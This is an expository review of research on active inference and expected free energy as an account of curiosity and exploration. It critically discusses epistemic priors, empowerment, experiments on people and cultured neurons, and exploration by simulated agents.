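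An agent with definite goals and a long enough planning horizon does not need to value information separately. Real animals plan over limited horizons, and may learn things whose use becomes clear only much later. Curiosity could substitute for the planning they cannot do. This would explain why natural selection might favour an epistemic term, but it is a different explanation from the claim that the term follows from minimising surprise.

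### Writing curiosity into the model as a prior

Nuijten and de Vries, engineers at Eindhoven University of Technology, have worked with colleagues on another way to connect G to F. The agent still minimises only F, but they change its generative model. Their approach is a form of planning as inference, in which an agent treats its goals as evidence and infers which actions would lead to them. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) adds to the model a prior for preferred states and three further factors called epistemic priors.

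| Epistemic prior | What it makes more probable | Related part of G |
|---|---|---|
| exp(entropy of the predicted states under a plan) | Plans that leave many states open | Risk |
| exp(−expected entropy of the observations in a state) | States with predictable observations | Ambiguity |
| exp(expected change in beliefs about parameters) | Observations that teach the agent how the world works | Novelty |

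With these priors in the model, F becomes the average G of the agent's plans, plus a constant and a complexity penalty for changing its beliefs. An agent that minimises F balances lowering the average G against keeping that penalty small.

In a simplified one-step version, the two-door agent first weights each action by its preferences alone, using exp(average of ln C). The weights are 0.100 for sitting, 0.140 for the switch and 0.110 for each walk. An epistemic prior then multiplies each weight by exp(information gain), which is 1 for sitting and 2 for the other actions. Normalising the results gives the same probabilities that the agent got from G at a precision of 1, including 0.342 for the switch.

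The calculation works because the prior contains the information gain that G rewards. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors so that G would appear. The same method could produce an agent that avoids information. If the prior multiplied each weight by exp(−information gain) instead, sitting would become the most probable action, at 0.358, and the probability of choosing the switch would fall to 0.250. That agent would also minimise F under its own model, so the result shows that minimising F can produce curiosity, but not that it always does.

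These priors are also unusual because they depend on the agent's current beliefs, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before the agent interprets its observations. Each change in the agent's beliefs about the future changes the priors, which change its beliefs again, so the agent has to repeat the calculation until the two agree. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) notes that the proof gives no procedure for finding priors and beliefs that agree, and supplies one in which the parts of the model exchange local messages.

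Later papers make the construction more explicit. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) proves that adding the priors is equivalent to adding certain entropy terms to F. The resulting objective still lacks a correction needed for proper planning. Waldeck uses such a correction when an agent must learn its model. Ordinary F rewards an agent for spreading its probability over many actions, and the correction cancels that reward. Each addition is included to make the agent plan in a particular way.

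Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, separate an agent's curiosity from its ability to use what it learns. They simulated a maze in which a cue showed which of two goals paid a reward. After visiting the cue, the agent resumed from a random position, so it had to adapt its next move to where it was. An agent with epistemic priors whose planned actions could not depend on future states visited the cue in every episode but achieved the best outcome in 1% of them. When its later actions could depend on those states and on which goal was rewarding, it achieved the best outcome in 98%. This reproduces the benefit of conditional planning without the explicit tree of possibilities used in *Sophisticated Inference*.

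Agents without epistemic priors never visited the cue in this maze, and Nuijten and de Vries conclude that such agents have no reason to seek information. The experiment does not fully support this, because they let the agent's planned actions depend directly on which goal was rewarding, whether or not it had visited the cue. Such an agent plans as though it will later know which goal is rewarding, so it sees no benefit in visiting the cue. An agent that sought only reward, but knew that it could learn this only from the cue, would have a good reason to go there. The cue would let it earn the full reward of 1, while guessing between the goals earns zero on average and a safe exit earns 0.33.

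### Starting from variety

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, starts from a broader principle. He compares active inference with two other theories of why agents act without external rewards. In the first, agents seek empowerment, which is the greatest influence their actions could have on what they later observe. In the second, maximum occupancy, agents try to follow as many different paths through the world as they can. Kiefer argues that all three theories describe agents that maximise entropy, or variety, under constraints.

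In the two-door room, finding out which door is ajar gives the agent more control, as measured by its empowerment. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. In a dark room with locked doors and no light switch, every action leads to darkness, so empowerment is zero. In the two-door room before the draught, the agent can choose between darkness, a lit view and an attempt at a door, so its empowerment is ln 3, or 1.099 nats. Walking left and walking right count as one option because each is equally likely to end outside or in a bump. Once the agent knows which door is ajar, it can choose between four different observations, and its empowerment rises to ln 4, or 1.386 nats.

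Kiefer derives a preference for unambiguous observations from empowerment and concludes that active inference agents are empowered too. In the derivation, Kiefer writes the information that policies carry about observations as the entropy of the policies minus the entropy of the observations given a policy, but the first term should be the entropy of the observations. If the two-door agent picks at random among its four actions before feeling the draught, Kiefer's expression gives 0.866 nats, while the correct value is 1.040. The general connection still holds, because the choice of action influences observations more when each action leads to a predictable result.

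Kiefer treats G as a prior over policies, as the 2017 theory does, which explains why an agent can use both F and G without counting free energy twice. Like Millidge and colleagues, he attributes the information gain to G's use of a forecast where F has a posterior. He concludes that exploration is at least as fundamental to agents as seeking reward, partly because G contains both drives whatever the agent's model. But the dispute is about whether G should contain both.

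Kiefer's broader argument relies on entropy maximisation as a principle of physics and of life. In discussing maximum occupancy, he shows that entropy alone does not make an agent behave sensibly. Simulated agents that maximise occupancy avoid death because a dead agent can do nothing more, so its future has no variety. But a real organism's body breaks down after death, which increases the entropy of the whole system, so an agent that simply maximised entropy should find death attractive. Kiefer concludes that the theory must assume an agent with a boundary to maintain and actions to choose from.

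This traces curiosity to something more general than the choice of one formula. If living things maximise variety while keeping themselves intact, an agent would have a reason to leave a monotonous room even when its bodily needs were met. But Kiefer assumes this drive towards variety from the start. His account therefore needs evidence that organisms have the drive, since the mathematics cannot establish it.

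### Minimising free energy in the present

The LessWrong post *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want* argues that an agent minimises only its present free energy, so it needs no formula for future free energy. In this account, the agent's own action is the only part of its present sensations it can change at once, so it takes whichever action it finds least surprising now. If it expects to enter the room with good food, entering the dark room would be more surprising, even though the food room holds more surprises later. Filling the food room with random numbers would not change the agent's choice, because it would encounter them only after choosing.

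This is a consistent way to describe the choice, but the result depends entirely on the prior over actions. If the two-door agent's prior comes from G, with the probabilities worked out earlier, the surprise of each action is 1.07 nats for the switch, 1.32 for either walk and 2.10 for sitting, so pressing the switch is the least surprising. If the prior instead gave sitting a probability of 0.7, sitting would be the least surprising action, and the agent would stay in the dark.

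According to the post, the prior comes from treating preferences about the future as evidence for present actions. Suppose the two-door agent assumes that it will be outside after two steps, and infers its first action from that. If it expects to choose its second action at random, walking to a door first gives it a 62.5% chance of being outside, while sitting and pressing the switch each give 25%. The agent would infer that it is about to walk, and would see no more reason to press the switch than to sit. If it instead expects to use what it sees, pressing the switch guarantees that it gets outside, but so does trying one door and then the other. The agent can value the light as a means of getting out, as any reward-seeking planner can. Without a preference about where it ended up, it would have nothing to treat as evidence, and curiosity would have to enter the prior in some other way.

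## Tests on people, cultured neurons and built agents

A modeller can make an agent explore or sit still by choosing its priors. A test of active inference therefore has to fix the priors in advance and compare the model with a rival. For curiosity, the most important rival is a reward-seeking agent with a bonus for exploring. Standard reinforcement learning has no built-in drive to explore, as *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* points out, so researchers have to add one. If they don't, the comparison will tend to favour active inference whenever people explore, whatever their reason. None of the experiments on people described below included such a rival.

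### Snacks and colours

*Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) tested the 2013 score, which adds the entropy of the outcomes to their expected utility. Twenty hungry students rated 18 snacks, and the researchers kept the six in the middle of each student's ranking. In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two selections of one to four different snacks. At the end, each student won a random snack from one of the selections they had chosen.

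A selection of four snacks has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, and a single snack has an entropy of zero. A person who likes both selections equally on average should have no preference if they only maximise expected utility, but should take the larger one if they follow the 2013 score.

All 20 students tended to prefer snacks they liked better, and 16 tended to prefer larger selections, 14 of them significantly. Three students significantly preferred smaller selections. In the trials where the two theories disagreed most clearly, 75% of choices agreed with surprise minimisation. The full surprise-minimising model also fitted 15 of the 20 students better than expected utility did. One student accounts for about two thirds of the model's total advantage, although the group-level model comparison limits the influence of such outliers.

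In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours and then saw one colour from the chosen set as a square on the screen. They preferred sets with more colours, although they could not win anything by doing so. This is some evidence that people like variety for its own sake, which defenders of active inference need to be true to explain why people would leave a comfortable dark room.

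The snack experiment compared active inference with expected utility alone and with expected utility plus an attitude to risk. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility theory could explain the results by adding a novelty bonus, but argue that active inference entails the preference for variety without one. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (Hartwig and Peters, 2021) similarly presents surprise minimisation as expected utility plus a value for keeping options open. But choices between snacks cannot show whether that value comes from free energy or from a bonus of the same size.

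A simpler explanation is that people like longer menus. Every snack in a selection was equally likely, so entropy rose only when the number of snacks did. Making some snacks more likely than others could have separated the effect of entropy from that of menu length. For example, four snacks with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.588 nats, less than the 0.693 of two equally likely snacks. If someone likes all the snacks equally, the 2013 score favours the two-snack menu, whereas a preference for longer menus favours the four-snack one.

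### Looking around and paying for advice

Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, tested whether people look where they expect to learn most. Their 22 participants saw a grid of four covered squares and uncovered a square by looking at it. A bird next to a cat meant "flee", a bird next to a seed meant "feed", and a bird diagonally opposite a seed meant "wait". Participants gained two points for a correct answer and lost four for a wrong one. They also lost a quarter of a point for the first look, half a point for the second, and so on.

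The researchers fitted one model with epistemic value and one with preferences alone. The model with epistemic value did better for every participant, by about 888 units of log evidence in total. But the models also needed routines that ignored what the person had already seen, such as scanning the squares like a line of text or going round them clockwise. People who relied less on these routines categorised the scenes better.

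The preference-only model planned just one move ahead. Uncovering a square earns no points by itself, so the model gave this little value. A person who cared only about points but planned far enough ahead would still explore the grid, because guessing among three equally likely categories loses two points on average, while a correct answer after two looks gains 1.25. The result is good evidence that people's eye movements depend on what they have yet to learn, but it doesn't show whether they value the information for its own sake.

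Other theories also use uncertainty to explain where people look. *A robotics-inspired scanpath model reveals the importance of uncertainty* describes a model that directs gaze in moving scenes based on uncertainty about object boundaries, without using expected free energy.

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used EEG to record electrical brain activity at the scalp while 25 participants collected apples over 120 trials. One path always gave six apples. The other gave between zero and twelve, with an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random. Participants could give a forest ranger one apple to find out the current context, but they had to learn the odds in each context from experience.

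Most people paid for the advice when they could. An active inference model fitted their choices better than two basic reinforcement learning models, neither of which had an exploration bonus. The active inference model had separate adjustable weights for reward, information about the context and information about the odds, so in practice it was very close to a reward-seeking model with a bonus for each kind of information.

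Here too, a planner that maximised only apples would pay the ranger for information once it had learned the odds. Without asking, it can expect six apples on either path. If it asks and then takes the better path, it can expect (9.6 + 6) / 2 − 1 = 6.8 apples.

In the EEG data, expected free energy correlated with activity in the frontal pole when people decided whether to ask, and with activity in the middle frontal gyrus when they chose a path. But expected free energy includes expected reward, which also correlated with activity in that gyrus on its own, so the recordings do not show that the brain adds reward and information as the formula does.

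Some recent comparisons concern inference more than curiosity. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* compares people's choices in a gambling task with a surprise-minimising model and four alternatives. All four lack the mechanism that infers which decision led to which reward, and three are versions of the surprise-minimising model with that mechanism switched off.

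In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) simulated a task in which rodents had to visit four places in a fixed order. The places changed between blocks of trials while the order stayed the same, so once their agent had learned the order, it only had to find the new places. Parts of the agent's model were active at a certain stage on the way to a goal, wherever the goal was, which qualitatively resembles the activity of some cells in the rodents' frontal cortex. The agent also did better than agents without reusable knowledge of the order. This result supports this way of storing a task, but it does not test whether rodents choose actions by expected free energy.

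### Neurons playing Pong

Brett Kagan and colleagues, including Friston, tested the free energy principle on living neurons in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022). They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a plate of electrodes and connected the culture to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses at eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the culture's activity moved the paddle.

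When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a short, regular burst of pulses. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to make their input more predictable, the culture should learn to hit the ball. In 20-minute sessions, cultures kept the ball in play longer after the first five minutes than during them. The control conditions did not show this improvement.

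In the control closest to a dark room, silent feedback, the researchers replaced the pulses after hits and misses with matching periods without stimulation. After a miss, the ball still restarted from a random position. Silence is predictable, so a culture that only minimised the entropy of its input might have learned to miss, whereas one that expected a steady flow of structured input, as in Friston's answer to the dark-room objection, might have learned to avoid the silence by hitting the ball. Cultures did not learn under silent feedback as they did with pulses. This does not support the idea that neurons will act to avoid an empty signal, although a culture may simply be unable to learn from a few seconds without a signal.

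The random pulses after a miss also lasted about 40 times as long as the regular burst after a hit, so predictability was not the only difference between them. Perhaps long, irregular stimulation disrupts the pattern of activity before it, while a short burst leaves the pattern intact. Patterns that led to hits would then persist even if the culture predicted nothing. A stricter test would match the number, strength and length of the pulses and vary only their regularity.

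Other scientists objected mainly to the words Kagan and colleagues used. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and about 30 other researchers argued in the journal *Neuron* that the results did not justify calling the cultures intelligent or sentient. Kagan's team had defined sentience narrowly, as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, but most readers would take "sentient" to mean that the neurons feel something. This criticism does not affect the finding that the cultures improved.

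The experiment also lacked a generative model of the culture's expectations with priors measured beforehand. The researchers used the free energy principle to make a successful prediction, but they could have made it from a theory that neurons change their connections until disruptive stimulation stops.

### Unstable worlds and the noisy television

Researchers have also built agents that seek or avoid surprise. Glen Berseth and colleagues introduced one called SMiRL (surprise-minimising reinforcement learning) in 2019. It continually estimates how probable different situations are from what it has seen so far in the episode, and its reward is the log-probability of the current situation under that estimate.

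In the game Tetris, blocks keep falling whatever the player does, and a growing pile leads to unfamiliar arrangements. The agent learned to clear rows without receiving points, because a nearly empty board stays familiar. Similar agents learned to dodge fireballs in a shooting game and to keep a simulated human body from falling over.

These results show that avoiding surprise can produce skilled behaviour when the world keeps disturbing the agent, but they do not explain why an agent would leave a quiet, dark room. SMiRL bases its expectations on its recent observations, so in a dark room where nothing changes, darkness would soon become its most rewarding observation. It would then have the same reason to stay as the agent that updated its preferences by counting dark steps.

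An agent that seeks prediction error instead of minimising it may keep watching a television that shows random pictures, because it can't learn to predict them. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 by placing a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel. The agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly with the television there.

The random lamp in the two-door room has the same effect. Its pictures stay surprising however often the agent presses the switch, while the real light stops being surprising once it has shown which door is ajar. An agent rewarded for surprise would therefore come to prefer the lamp, which has no value to an agent that seeks information about the doors.

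How well active inference avoids this trap depends on the formula. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2025) use a version that rewards uncertainty about the agent's next state and penalises outcomes it does not prefer. They note that uncertainty can arise because the agent hasn't learned enough or because the world is random. An agent that valued uncertainty alone could therefore keep choosing actions with random results, which they call the "curiosity trap". Their agent needs its preferences to steer it away from those actions. An agent that values expected information gain instead avoids a purely random source even without such preferences.

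### Planning in grids and learned models

*A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* compares agents with and without epistemic priors in two small worlds whose rules they already know. In one, the shortest route to the goal crosses squares that may send the agent into a trap, while a longer route is safe. Reaching the goal scores 1 and falling into the trap scores −1. The agent with epistemic priors took the safe route in all 100 episodes and averaged 1.00, while the agent without them averaged 0.22.

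In the other world, the agent can see only part of a room and has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. With epistemic priors, it saw the key after an average of 1.28 steps, compared with 2.0 without them. Its average reward was also higher (0.92 versus 0.82).

The rival method in both worlds was KL control, which tends to plan as though chance events will turn out in its favour. Its poor result in the first world may reflect that optimism more than a lack of curiosity. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, later corrected the optimism separately by keeping the agent's beliefs about how the world responds fixed during planning. Their agent without information terms also has this correction, so their comparison is a clearer test of curiosity.

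Their agents also had to learn from scratch how the world works, using neural networks. They faced four standard control problems: swinging up a pendulum, driving a weak car up a hill, raising the tip of a two-part arm (the acrobot) and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Rewards were the same everywhere except near the goal, so an agent that had not yet found it had nothing to guide it. The table shows the share of time each agent spent at the goal in its tenth episode, averaged over ten runs. PETS is a reinforcement learning method that learns a model and plans with it.

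| Problem | Full agent | Without information terms | PETS | PETS with tuned exploration bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 5% |

The agent without information terms behaved most like the occupant of a dark room. The goal lay beyond its planning horizon, so every plan looked equally good and it stayed near its starting point. On the acrobot it visited only 0.2% of the possible situations, while the full agent visited 17%. The cart-pole was an exception because the pole often swings upright by accident, so even an agent without information terms discovers the goal.

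Unlike the studies of people, this comparison includes a competing agent with an exploration bonus, and the researchers chose the best size of bonus for each problem. The full agent still did clearly better on the pendulum and the acrobot. But the formula for G doesn't account for the whole advantage, because on the cart-pole the agent without information terms also beat PETS, by 89% to 42%. Its learned model and way of planning must have helped too.

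The choice of measure also affects the results. Nuijten and de Vries planned to count successful episodes, but after the runs they switched to time at the goal because random actions on the acrobot often counted as a success. With the original measure, the full agent's lead over PETS with a bonus is significant on the mountain car but not on the acrobot.

The results also show that G still requires weighing exploration against reward, because setting the scale of the preferences amounts to choosing an exploration bonus. G has a practical advantage, since one scale worked for all four problems, while the best bonus for PETS ranged from 0 to 10. The model assumes that every situation is equally noisy, so the results don't show how the agent would cope with a noisy television.

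Some other methods, such as Thompson sampling, explore well without an information term. Thompson sampling draws one possibility at random from its beliefs and acts as though it were true, so it sometimes tries uncertain options. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses active inference to decide which treatment to give each participant in an experiment. In simulations, active inference was competitive with Thompson sampling and sometimes beat it. Its performance depended on the strength of its preferences.

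### Two food sources

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) compared active inference with maximum occupancy, the rival theory in which agents keep as many future paths open as they can. They simulated both kinds of agent in a grid of 25 squares with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, and a meal restores up to 15. Food comes and goes at random at each source, and an agent can tell whether a source has food only when it is at that source.

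The active inference agent had no preference among locations or energy levels, except for a strong preference against having no energy. When it always took the best-scoring action, it went to one of the two food sources and stayed nearby. The maximum occupancy agent kept travelling between them. It roamed when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less.

The active inference agent's behaviour depended on its precision, which sets how consistently it takes the best-scoring action. At a precision of 10, it spent 99.8% of its time at a single source and survived for an average of 4,883 steps. At 0.5, it explored most of the grid but survived for an average of only 539 steps. At 0.8, it survived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent and made similarly variable choices, but the two used the grid differently.

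| Measure | Active inference (precision 0.8) | Maximum occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| Time spent on a food source | 41% | 26% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 22% | 42% |

At high precision, the active inference agent resembles an occupant of Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room. It has what its body needs and doesn't leave out of curiosity. This is partly because the score favours places with reliable observations, which the researchers put at the food sources in this grid.

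Measuring information gain directly would not change this much. If the agent stays at a source, there is a 20% chance at each step that food will appear or disappear, so each new observation is worth 0.500 nats. After a long absence, the other source is equally likely to have food or not, so checking it is worth 0.693 nats. But walking there takes eight steps, and the agent could gain 4 nats in that time by staying. As with a noisy television, there is always something new to see at the food source, although here the information helps the agent eat. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more in a world with uncertainty in many places.

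They also had to choose how heavily to penalise the active inference agent for dying. They used a penalty of 100, although the agent's stated preferences imply about 1,382. With the higher penalty, it lived longer and explored even less. With no penalty, it could come to prefer near-starvation to being well fed. The penalty of 100 therefore gave the agent a better chance to explore than its own preferences would have.

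The comparison shows that two accounts of exploration can make different predictions even when the agents survive for about the same time. It includes no animal data, so it does not show which account is closer to the truth. Researchers could test the two accounts by giving animals two unreliable feeders and recording whether the animals travel between them more when well fed.

### When a model fails

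Individual active inference models can fail such tests. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) fits three of these models to simulated choices from Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates each action's value from past rewards. None fitted well, so active inference models with a fixed structure cannot reproduce every pattern of choice.

The general principle is much harder to test in this way. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that any behaviour, given a reward function, is ideal Bayesian decision-making under some set of priors. They consider this a strength, because researchers can describe people by the priors that explain their choices. But it also means choices alone cannot refute the claim that someone minimises free energy under some model. Three students contradicted the 2013 score by preferring smaller selections of snacks, but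 a modeller could still accommodate them by adding a preference for certainty.

Moreno-Bote (2026) challenges the principle more directly, with a mathematical argument, in *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control*. He accepts the aim of making desired observations as probable as possible, but argues that an agent does better by maximising that probability directly than by minimising free energy as a bound on surprise. Friston had told Thornton that free energy matters because an agent can compute it but cannot compute surprise. If Moreno-Bote is right, an agent that can maximise the probability directly could do better without free energy.
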